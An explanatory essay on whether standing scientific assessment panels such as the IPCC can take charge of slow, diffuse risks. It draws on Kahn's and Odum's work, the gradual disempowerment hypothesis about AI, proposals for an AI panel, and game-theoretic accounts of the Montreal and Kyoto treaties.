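# Scientific assessment panels as owners of slow, diffuse technological risks

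## Slow, diffuse risks and what it means to own one

A scientific assessment panel is a standing group of experts that reviews the research on a subject at regular intervals and reports its findings to governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first report in 1990, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI). Such panels have no power to set limits, refuse permission or impose penalties. Governments still turn to them for slow, diffuse risks, which are harms that accumulate over years from many separate acts, none of which causes the harm alone. Climate change is one such risk. The loss of human influence as work and decisions pass to AI systems may be another, and it is an open question whether a panel that can only report could take charge of it.

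When a tank bursts at a chemical plant, the injured can be identified, investigators can trace the failure to a valve or a skipped inspection, and an inspectorate can suspend the operator's licence. With a slow, diffuse risk, the harm is spread thinly over a large population, some of it not yet born. Many contributions combine to cause the harm, and each contributor can truthfully say that the total would be much the same without theirs. Most contributors also break no law. A regulator who examines one application at a time may correctly approve every one without anyone having decided that the total is acceptable.

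A harm that is both slow and diffuse has no culprit and creates no emergency. A fuel tank that leaks into groundwater for twenty years causes slow harm, but a court can order its owner to pay. A bank run is diffuse, since it consists of thousands of lawful withdrawals, but it is over in days and no finance ministry can miss it.

Some governments have begun to sort risks along similar lines. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) is its first assessment devoted to medium- and long-term risks, and it covers 26 of them, from antimicrobial resistance to the effects of AI. Acute risks are events severe enough to need an emergency response, and they have a separate register. Chronic risks erode the economy, community life or national security over a longer period, and they can make acute risks more likely or worse, as climate change does with floods. *Chronic risks analysis* found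 that the usual method of scoring a risk by its probability and impact works less well for systemic, persistent harms, so it relied on scenarios and maps of how the risks interact.

A risk that develops slowly can still end abruptly. In *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*, the International Risk Governance Council, which studies how institutions handle risk, describes dangers that non-experts can hardly discern at first but that may end in a "critical transition", a shift of the whole system into a different state. The council advises governments to look beyond traditional administrative boundaries because such risks cross them. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open who should be responsible for doing so.

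### The tyranny of small decisions

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, gave the underlying mechanism its usual name in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only way into town that was reliable in all weather. People therefore drove, flew or took the bus in good conditions and used the train only in bad ones. Fares did not cover the cost of the service, so the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers.

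In Kahn's algebra, if one hundred consumers each choose option *x*, the market produces the large decision *X*, where *X* = 100*x*. It does not follow that those hundred people would have voted for *X* if asked. For example, suppose 1,000 residents would each pay $20 a year, on top of their fares, to know that the train will be there when snow shuts the road, and suppose the line loses $15,000 a year. Together they value its survival at $20,000, which is more than the loss, so the line is worth keeping. But nobody offers to sell them that assurance. On a given morning they choose only between driving and taking the train, and one fare barely changes the odds of closure, so it would be irrational to take closure into account. Each of them drives, assuming the train will still be running next week, and eventually the line closes.

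The argument's weak point is its claim about what people would have chosen. Kahn suggested testing this by asking whether residents would have pledged more in prepaid tickets than they actually spent on fares, but his evidence that they would have was introspection. Some services close because few people want them, and people would not necessarily have voted against a large total just because nobody voted for it. Somebody has to establish what the total is, and then whether the people who live with it would have accepted it.

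William Odum, an ecologist at the University of Virginia, applied the idea to the environment. He wrote in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) that almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and local boards converted hundreds of small tracts one after another without an overall plan, and together they made a large-scale change that no legislature ever debated. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. Like Kahn, he offered no survey to prove it, but the loss is measured in acres and does not depend on his guess.

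Higher levels of government are supposed to set rules that constrain choices at the lower ones, but in Odum's account the central question of how much marsh a coast should have never reaches them, because nobody asks it. Strengthening the national agencies seemed to him an obvious remedy, but he doubted that it would do much, since those agencies get tangled in their own procedures and leave matters to the lower levels by default. Politicians find it easier to rule on one tract of land than to defend a plan for a whole coast. Scientists have a similar incentive to think small, because grants and tenure reward well-defined, short-term problems. Odum therefore asked for "at least a few scientists who study whole systems", alongside planners and politicians able to see the combined effect of their own decisions. The first part of that request nearly describes an assessment panel, but he did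 not expect it to work without the second, and he was pessimistic about both.

### Loss of human influence as a proposed case

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. The title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions replace people with AI a step at a time. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns misuse or a sudden seizure of control by a system pursuing its own ends. The paper's scenario requires neither, nor does it require a sharp jump in what AI can do.

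Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that these institutions, for all their failures, broadly deliver things people want, and they see two reasons for this. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to function, which constrains them even when nobody is trying to steer them. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

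AI then weakens the dependence in a different way in each sphere. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms serve people because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. If AI can do the harder tasks too, wages stop being households' main source of income, and firms produce for whoever or whatever does the spending. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a competitor that does not, so good intentions at any single firm make little difference.

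Culture is the least familiar part of the case. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, and a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Once AI systems write, select and pass on a large share of what circulates, ideas can spread without benefiting the people who hold them, which weakens that limit.

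Finally, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that depend on an educated workforce and a willing army have had reason to build schools and extend rights, and soldiers and clerks can refuse orders. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and automates its police and administration has less to fear or gain from its citizens. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources and tends to be less accountable to its population.

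Kulveit and colleagues argue that these spheres cannot be relied on to check one another, because influence between them works in either direction. Voters can tax the AI companies and governments can regulate the media, but companies can also use their wealth to shape legislation and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Rescuing one sphere can also weaken another. If a government replaces lost wages with payments to its citizens, they depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them for taxes, which removes one of the supports of democracy. And because competition rewards automation everywhere, no sphere stays strong enough for long to correct the others. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result.

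This is a contested hypothesis. It depends largely on whether AI will replace human thinking across nearly the whole range of work or will mostly make human workers more productive, as earlier technology did. It also depends on whether rights and elections can outlast the bargaining power that helped to produce them. Rentier states offer some evidence on this, but they are a mild test, since even an oil kingdom has needed human soldiers and engineers. The weakest step seems to be the claim that harm spreads from one sphere to the next. Evidence that wealth can corrupt politics shows that harm can spread this way, but not whether harm or correction will usually prevail. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, so that example also supports the opposing view. The paper's claims are hedged ("could", "might", "plausibly") and rest on mechanisms and historical comparison, with little measurement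 of any decline in human influence so far.

But if the hypothesis is right, disempowerment would resemble the loss of Odum's marshes. Each hiring decision, automated office and AI-written article would be lawful and small, and no regulator would be responsible for the sum. It would also be harder to deal with in at least two ways. First, it would be harder to measure. Nobody has yet settled on a unit or a baseline for human influence, whereas a marsh has an area, and the ordinary indicators could mislead for years. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. They also describe a milder version of the scenario in which people grow richer while their say in economic decisions shrinks. Second, a legislature can still function after losing half its wetlands, but disempowerment would wear down the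 voters and institutions that a warning would have to reach, so a late warning might be worth very little.

### The tasks of an owner

The owner of a risk is a body with a standing duty to see that someone watches it, assesses it, warns of it and acts on it. This arrangement is familiar for sudden disasters. The UK Government's response to the country's COVID-19 inquiry, for example, describes internal plans for each catastrophic risk that divide the work between the Cabinet Office, which coordinates across government, and a lead department. The arrangements for chronic risks are looser. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* page says that the government encourages policy makers to consider what such risks might mean for their own areas. The analysis of these risks is a snapshot, and its countermeasures are examples that may not reflect current policy. According to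 another answer on Parallel Parliament, the science and technology department keeps a separate register of AI risks, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Listing a risk in a register does not by itself oblige anyone to act on it.

It helps to divide acting into deciding and enforcing, which gives an owner five tasks. The Connecticut and Massachusetts marshes can illustrate them.

Watching means keeping a record of the total, in this case by regularly surveying how much marsh remains, regardless of any single permit. A panel can do this only through data that agencies and researchers have already collected, and where no one collects any, it can do little more than point out the gap.

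Assessing means judging from the record how much marsh has gone, why it went, what follows for fisheries and flooding, and how sure anyone can be. Panels exist to do this work, which Odum thought individual scientists had too little reason to take on.

Warning means telling the people who could act, early enough for it to matter. A panel is well placed to do this, and a fixed schedule of reports is especially useful for a harm that never produces a dramatic event to force it onto the agenda. But a warning has to reach someone responsible for the problem, and a report on the whole coast can't do that if no official is responsible for all of it.

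Deciding what to do about a risk means settling how much loss is too much and who must give something up. Evidence can inform that decision but is not enough to make it. Ecologists can estimate how another thousand acres of housing would affect the fish catch, but people who answer to the public must decide whether the housing justifies that effect. A panel can set out the consequences of each option and could even recommend a limit, but the recommendation would not be binding.

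Enforcing means refusing the next permit, or fining the landowner who builds without one. It requires regulatory power, which a panel by definition lacks.

A panel can therefore assess risks and issue warnings on its own, monitor risks with the help of others, and prepare decisions but not make them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly separate measuring human influence from interventions such as requiring human oversight or taxing AI revenue, and they want progress on both. They also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it. On that view, even a body with full powers to decide and enforce might struggle, so a panel's lack of those powers is a less decisive objection to it than it first appears.

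People disagree about how far good assessment and timely warning lead others to act on a risk. Some hold that a standing panel is enough to start action, because governments that share an authoritative account of a harm find it harder to ignore and easier to negotiate over. Sceptics hold that a panel without power changes little, and that its reports accumulate while the small decisions that add to the harm go on as before. Others hold that assessment works when the law ties it to particular decisions, so that an official must consider the total harm before approving another project that would add to it.

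## The case for a standing scientific panel on the IPCC model

People who think a standing panel can be enough to start action usually have the IPCC in mind. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Its unpaid authors read what other scientists have published and judge how much of it holds up, but the panel does no research of its own. Governments have a large say at the beginning and end of each report, and scientists do most of the work in between.

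### How the IPCC makes a report

Work on a report begins with scoping, in which experts draft a chapter-by-chapter outline and the member governments amend and approve it. This stage gets little publicity, but governments argue over it. When they met in 2025 to settle the outline of the next volume on physical science, they disagreed over how to treat tipping points, whether to use the word "storyline" and whether to mention historical emissions alongside carbon budgets, according to the Third World Network, a group of non-governmental organisations that follows the talks. Authors can still raise a subject that the outline omits, but it will probably get less space.

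Governments and outside organisations then nominate authors. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, a Stanford AI researcher, describes how a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions, disciplines and sexes. Those chosen join one of three working groups. One covers the physical science, another the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and the third ways of limiting it. They settle disagreements by discussion rather than by voting. If discussion fails, they may present rival interpretations side by side.

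Drafts usually pass through three rounds of review under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* of its reports. Outside experts comment on an early draft, experts and governments on a revised one, and governments on the summary. Each chapter has review editors, who check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. The IPCC (2024) rules on author roles require these editors to ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

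This process takes time. The IPCC's special report on cities, which is shorter than a full assessment, is scheduled to take two years from the authors' first meeting in March 2025 to governments' approval of the summary in March 2027. The timetable includes eight weeks for experts to comment on the first draft in autumn 2025 and another eight for governments and experts to comment in the middle of 2026. Full assessments have appeared every five to eight years.

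The authors must also use a fixed vocabulary with two scales to express how sure they are. Confidence is a judgement in words, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, which authors use only when they can justify a number. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. An author may have high confidence that a trend exists but be unable to put a probability on how far it will go.

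Governments "accept" the chapters of a finished report without going through them line by line. Acceptance means, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a fact sheet, that they regard the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. They review the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a session that lasts about a week, and must agree on every sentence. The scientists who wrote the report are in the room and can veto any change that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments put so much effort into the summary because it is the part that people use. Its sentences end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations, as *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly account of these sessions, points out.

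### One sentence in Madrid

The best-known sentence to come through this process dates from 1995, when the IPCC was finishing its second assessment. Benjamin Santer, an atmospheric scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the chapter on whether people had already changed the climate. He and his co-authors reviewed studies that compared the observed pattern of warming with the patterns models produced when researchers added greenhouse gases and sulphate particles. The patterns matched more closely than natural variation would easily explain, although estimates of that variation were still rough.

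Delegates met in Madrid that November to approve the summary. The draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence on climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, other delegations and the authors defended the finding, and the delegates spent a long time looking for another adjective. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, suggested "discernible". Governments approved the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

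This sentence was weaker but arguably more accurate. "Appreciable" describes the size of the influence, whereas "discernible" means only that scientists could detect it, which is what the studies had tested. Santer then revised his chapter to address comments and match the summary, and the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. The IPCC replied that its procedures had called for the revisions. Such changes are still possible, but the fact sheet on approval limits them to minor edits and those needed for consistency with the summary, and they have to be listed in writing.

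### Why agreement among experts might move governments

Peter Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, supplied much of the theory behind the hope that such sentences matter. He argued that governments often do not know what they want on technical questions, whereas many accounts of diplomacy assume that they do know and bargain to get it. Whether a country gains from a treaty on marine pollution depends on currents, chemistry and the health of fish stocks. A foreign minister cannot work that out from her existing understanding of the national interest, so she has to ask someone.

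The people she asks may belong to what Haas, in a 1992 article, called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who agree on what causes a problem and what counts as good evidence about it. They also share some values and a broad idea of what policy should achieve. When officials are uncertain, they ask these experts who is harmed, by what and how badly. Some of the experts take posts in ministries or join delegations, where their account becomes the usual way of thinking about the problem and changes what the government sees as its own interest. If several governments rely on members of the same network, their views of their interests converge and they have less to bargain over.

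Haas developed the theory by studying the Mediterranean, where governments agreed on a joint plan against pollution in 1975. Many officials then worried mainly about oil from tankers. Marine scientists and ecologists, with support from the UN Environment Programme, drew attention to sewage, rivers and coastal factories, and in 1980 governments signed a treaty on pollution from land. Algeria had at first resisted controls as a threat to its industrial growth. In Haas's account, it changed its position after environmental specialists gained influence within the government, and the countries where such specialists had the most influence generally did the most to control pollution. The evidence is suggestive, but the UN programme also gave laboratories money and equipment, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from persuasion.

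Slow, diffuse risks seem to suit this theory. Nobody can work out their interest in such a risk from an accident or a bill for damages, so experts have more room to shape how governments understand it. Experts have less room when some parties already know exactly what they stand to lose. Saudi Arabia could tell how a finding about fossil fuels would affect an oil exporter without help from an epistemic community, and a company that earns its revenue by automating work is in a similar position.

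It is also unclear whether the IPCC fits the theory. Haas later argued, in a 2004 article on when governments listen to scientists, that science has more influence when it develops independently of policy, and he thought governments controlled the IPCC too tightly. Members of an epistemic community also want a particular kind of policy, whereas the IPCC aims to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so it may describe a policy's effects but not recommend the policy. Someone can therefore accept Haas's account of how experts change governments' minds and still doubt that the IPCC is the best body to do it.

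One argument for the IPCC model that does not depend on Haas is its schedule, since a publication date gives ministers a day on which they have to respond. If somebody had been due to report on New England's marshes every six years, the question that Odum thought nobody asked would have come up at least three times between 1950 and 1970.

The fixed vocabulary helps too, because delegations that disagree about what to do can still agree on what "very likely" means. It also lets readers compare one report with the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it found this "very likely", and in 2013 it found it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century. In 2021 it called the human contribution to warming "unequivocal". A government that did nothing over those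 twenty years cannot plausibly claim that it was not warned, and its voters can check when each finding was published.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

By 2023 several groups wanted to copy different parts of the IPCC model for AI. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that politicians were about to regulate something they did not understand. They wanted an independent body of experts to report regularly on what AI systems could do, where companies were deploying them and what might come within three years. To limit conflicts of interest, they said it should do no primary research and make no policy proposals. They also expected it to be cheap to run.

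A fuller version followed eight days later. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles under which the panel would avoid acquiring regulatory authority and would protect companies' intellectual property. The panel would go further than the IPCC by helping to create measures of AI's progress where agreed ones did not exist. The proposal depends heavily on companies' willingness to share information, and one of its signatories was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose systems the panel would assess. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness before any law required it. That may happen, but the IPCC has not had to rely on such an expectation as much, because most climate research is public.

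In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already considered a Commission on Frontier AI, which governments would set up to build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. They saw its appeal because some risks may call for international action before they materialise and experts disagree about where the technology is heading, but they were lukewarm overall. One recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while advanced AI had nothing comparable. A commission might first have to organise workshops, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as the UN-backed panel on biodiversity did. Ho and colleagues suggested that it could use line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most, but thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the pace of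 change.

In 2024, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis proposed dividing the scientific assessment of AI between a UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), they considered shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity, but did not think a single report could meet the needs of every state. The UN panel would involve policymakers, as the IPCC does, and would cover benefits as well as risks to give as many countries as possible a reason to take part. The existing report would continue and concentrate on advanced AI. The UN voted to establish an AI panel in August 2025 (Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*,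 2025).

Bommasani wanted to leave governments out almost entirely. He distinguished between producing evidence, gathering it and forming a consensus about what it shows. He thought the *International AI Safety Report*, with its 96 expert authors, already gathered evidence well, but that nobody was responsible for forming a consensus. He proposed giving that job to NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. It could begin cheaply, with a standing working group, a track for papers that try to settle policy questions, and debates with surveys of members' opinions before and after. Bommasani acknowledged that AI companies provide much of the conference's funding, but thought it could manage the problem through rules on conflicts of interest.

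These proposals differ a good deal in whether they would cover a slow change such as the loss of human influence. Suleyman and colleagues would exclude it, because they restrict their panel to safety and security and leave other questions to other bodies. Some of the data they want would still help track it, especially a record of who is deploying AI and where. The NeurIPS plan is an even poorer fit. Bommasani's two worked examples are how to choose tests for AI models and how to set the thresholds at which rules apply to them, topics he chose because they depend on technical expertise. Machine-learning researchers could form a consensus on these, but they have no special authority on whether elections still constrain governments.

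The commission that Ho and colleagues describe could cover slow change. Its possible subjects include the distribution of AI's benefits, and Ho and colleagues list worker displacement among AI's challenges, although their main concerns are misuse and accidents. The UN panel that Pouget and Dennis had in mind has the broadest remit and so the most room for slow change, but a broad remit does not guarantee that a panel will attend to it. Scholefield and colleagues left labour market risks out of their own review because the proposals they were comparing did not directly apply to them. An AI panel that took slow change seriously would need something like the IPCC's second and third working groups, in which economists and other social scientists work alongside natural scientists, and none of these proposals discusses this in detail.

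### Consensus and understatement

A more troubling objection is that the IPCC model may systematically produce warnings that are too mild. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The participants liked the idea of a body that combines many independent risk models, as the IPCC does, but noted that consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI panel to face similar pressure, since AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

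The workshop did not test this claim, so other evidence matters. Governments do weaken the summaries. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* summary describes how large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, softened the message. Its account draws on the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, the only outlet allowed to observe the session that completed the sixth assessment. This shows pressure on the wording, but not that the science in the chapters was too cautious.

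Sea level is the clearest case of the IPCC understating a risk. The fourth assessment, in 2007, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because models could not yet represent it and the authors could not agree on a figure. The report acknowledged the omission, but readers who saw only the range would have missed the most dangerous possibility. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that seeking consensus generally has this effect, because authors agree most readily on expected outcomes with numbers attached and so give less attention to less certain extremes. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported that satellites had measured a rise of about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the 2.0 in the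 IPCC's earlier central projection.

The same comparison found that temperatures had risen about as the IPCC projected. The first assessment, in 1990, projected faster warming than followed, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than its main scenario assumed. The IPCC has therefore not always understated climate change. Its record suggests that consensus reports do well where the science is mature and are likely to be too cautious where experts still disagree about the mechanism.

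Governments were not solely to blame, because scientists had left out the ice before any delegate saw the summary. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, traced this caution to the norms of science. They argued that researchers value restraint, fear being called alarmist, and usually demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. If they are right, removing governments from the process would not solve the problem, and a panel run by NeurIPS would have it too. Bommasani concedes that consensus has this problem, and he adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

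This problem would especially affect an assessment of the loss of human influence. Economists can measure wages and employment, and a panel could probably agree on what the figures show. Agreeing on whether a decline in workers' bargaining power was weakening democracy would be much harder. The report would likely have a long chapter on wages and a few guarded paragraphs on everything else. But if wages rise at first, as in the model by Kulveit and colleagues, the wage chapter that everyone could agree on might be the most misleading part of the report.

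A panel can partly address this by reporting extreme possibilities separately from its central estimate. The IPCC's 2021 summary did so for sea level, warning that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and it attached low confidence to the figure. Governments approved that warning, which is encouraging, but it came fourteen years after the criticism by Oppenheimer and colleagues, and climate scientists had the advantage of a physical quantity to report.

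Defenders of the IPCC reply that approval is worth some weakening of the text because it commits governments to the findings. A delegation that has gone through the text line by line cannot easily dispute the science at the next negotiation. Bommasani cites research by Riousset and colleagues that says the summary has a "perceived binding force", since governments are not supposed to renegotiate its content in the UN climate talks. On this view, a blunter report that no government had agreed to would be easier to ignore.

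Events in 2018 weakened that reply somewhat. In October, governments meeting in South Korea approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming after a week of disputes over equity and gaps in knowledge. Bose and Raman (2018), in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*, note that the United States nevertheless refused to endorse the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the report, and were willing only to "note" it. They did not, however, ask the conference to adopt different findings. Approval seems to create a real but narrow commitment, which makes the science harder to reopen but does not oblige anyone to act on it.

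For AI, that commitment might have greater drawbacks for governments and bring them smaller benefits. The authors' veto stops delegates from inserting claims that the chapters do not support, but it is less effective at stopping them from leaving out true ones. It also works only if the chapters rest on solid research. Ho and colleagues point out that an AI panel on the IPCC model would have state-nominated experts and no established discipline like climate science to shield them from political interests. In Madrid, Santer could defend his sentence with published comparisons of models and observations, but an author defending a sentence about the loss of human influence would, for now, have mostly arguments and historical analogies.

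## The case that assessment without regulatory power changes little

In July 1997, less than two years after governments approved the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding of a "discernible human influence on global climate", the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. Ten years earlier, senators had voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had advised the government on both problems. Sceptics about assessment panels say the votes differed because the ozone treaty would bring the country large gains at little cost and a climate treaty would not. On this view, governments follow their interests no matter how often a panel reports.

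### Treaties as a game between states

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because no world government can make a country sign it or keep to it. That means each country must do better by joining and complying than by staying out.

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their emissions of a pollutant. Each cut is worth $3 billion to every country, including the one that makes it. The table shows one country's net gain, in billions of dollars, at three costs per cut.

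| What happens | A cut costs $1bn | A cut costs $11bn | A cut costs $40bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This country cuts alone | +2 | −8 | −37 |
| The other nine cut and this one does not | +27 | +27 | +27 |
| All ten cut | +29 | +19 | −10 |

If a cut costs $1 billion, a country gains by making it whatever the others do, so the countries hardly need a treaty. If it costs $40 billion, the cut is not worth making even if every country makes it. At $11 billion, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. All would be better off if everyone cut than if nobody did, but each would do better still if only the other nine cut.

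A treaty can solve part of this problem. Suppose a cut costs each member $11 billion and the members do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would not cut, since each would pay $11 billion for $9 billion in benefits. Four would, because each would get $12 billion. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its $1 billion gain, so all four stay. But a fifth member would gain by leaving, because the other four would keep cutting and it would collect $12 billion for nothing instead of a net $4 billion. The treaty therefore ends up with four of the ten countries as members.

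*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) formally proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200.

Negotiators can also change the payoffs, for example with trade sanctions. If sanctions cost countries that stay out $9 billion each in lost trade, the tenth country in the example would get $18 billion by staying out and $19 billion by joining, so it would join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer includes trade sanctions, whereas the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had none. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) credits Montreal's success partly to its credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

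The countries in this game already know the payoffs, and at $11 billion most of them still fail to cooperate. A scientific report might persuade them that a cut is worth $4 billion to each of them rather than $3 billion, but they would still want the others to pay.

### What the United States stood to gain

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He took the US Environmental Protection Agency's figures for Montreal from one of Barrett's books, and compiled those for Kyoto from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Both sets are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

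| For the United States | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's terms, acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's terms, acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, and would have lost from the Kyoto Protocol even if every other party had complied. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma in either case.

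Most of the projected benefit of the Montreal Protocol came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected skin cancer to cause more than five million deaths by 2165 if governments did nothing, and about 200,000 if they halved CFC use. It also used a low discount rate, which gives deaths in the distant future nearly as much weight as deaths today. If only the United States made cuts, the main benefit would be delay. The EPA expected American cuts alone to reduce ozone loss from 15.7% to 10.4% by 2050, but only from 50% to 49% by 2100.

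Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it set modest targets for rich countries and none for developing ones. Their cost estimate of $325 billion assumes the countries with targets could trade emission permits with each other. It falls to $91 billion if the whole world trades and rises to $852 billion if nobody does. The zero benefit from acting alone is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

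The contrast is probably less stark than it looks in the table. Sunstein concedes that a lower discount rate could greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases, so the difference between the treaties depends partly on how analysts valued the future. Estimates of Kyoto's cost also varied widely. An early Clinton administration analysis put it at $70 to $110 a year on the average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household. *Warming the World* also came out three years after the Senate's vote, so its figures are only a proxy for the rougher sense of the costs that senators had at the time.

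Sunstein calculated that Kyoto would bring the world a net loss of $242 billion, or about half that if Eastern Europe's permit sales count as a gain. But Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, reckoned that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made their cuts cheaply, though he doubted that they would. Sunstein later wrote that a sensible climate agreement would bring benefits far greater than its costs, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012).

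The behaviour of other governments, all of which had access to the same science, supports the interest-based account without relying on these estimates. Britain resisted controls on CFCs while Imperial Chemical Industries, a major exporter of them, had influence with the government. Under Kyoto, Germany accepted a cut of 8% when its emissions had already fallen by 10% after reunification, and Russia promised not to exceed a level when its emissions were already 30% below it. *Contrasting approaches* (Benedick, 1999) reports that only 16 countries had ratified Kyoto by November 1999, and that none of them was a significant emitter.

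The *Environmental Law Reporter* published a version of Sunstein's article alongside a response by Daniel Magraw, *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. Magraw argued that the comparison played down the differences between the two problems, that cost-benefit analysis was unreliable, and that governments also act for other reasons. Sunstein does not deny that moral commitments matter, and he warns against drawing general conclusions from two cases. But he thinks a country that expects to pay much more than it receives is unlikely to be an enthusiastic member of any treaty.

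### How governments learn their interests

The main reply to Barrett and Sunstein is Haas's point that governments often learn from experts what their interests are. No government could have known before 1974 that CFCs threatened its citizens. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how the chemicals would release ozone-destroying chlorine high in the atmosphere. Three years earlier, an estimate had linked each 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. The EPA needed research of this kind to estimate benefits in the trillions of dollars.

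American policy also changed with estimates of ozone loss. In 1982, after the projections had fallen, members of the US delegation said they would not have banned CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s had they known what they had since learned. Science was not the only influence, because Ronald Reagan, who was sceptical of regulation, had since become president. But he was still president in 1987, when his officials disagreed over whether to seek deep cuts in CFCs. A study by his Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls.

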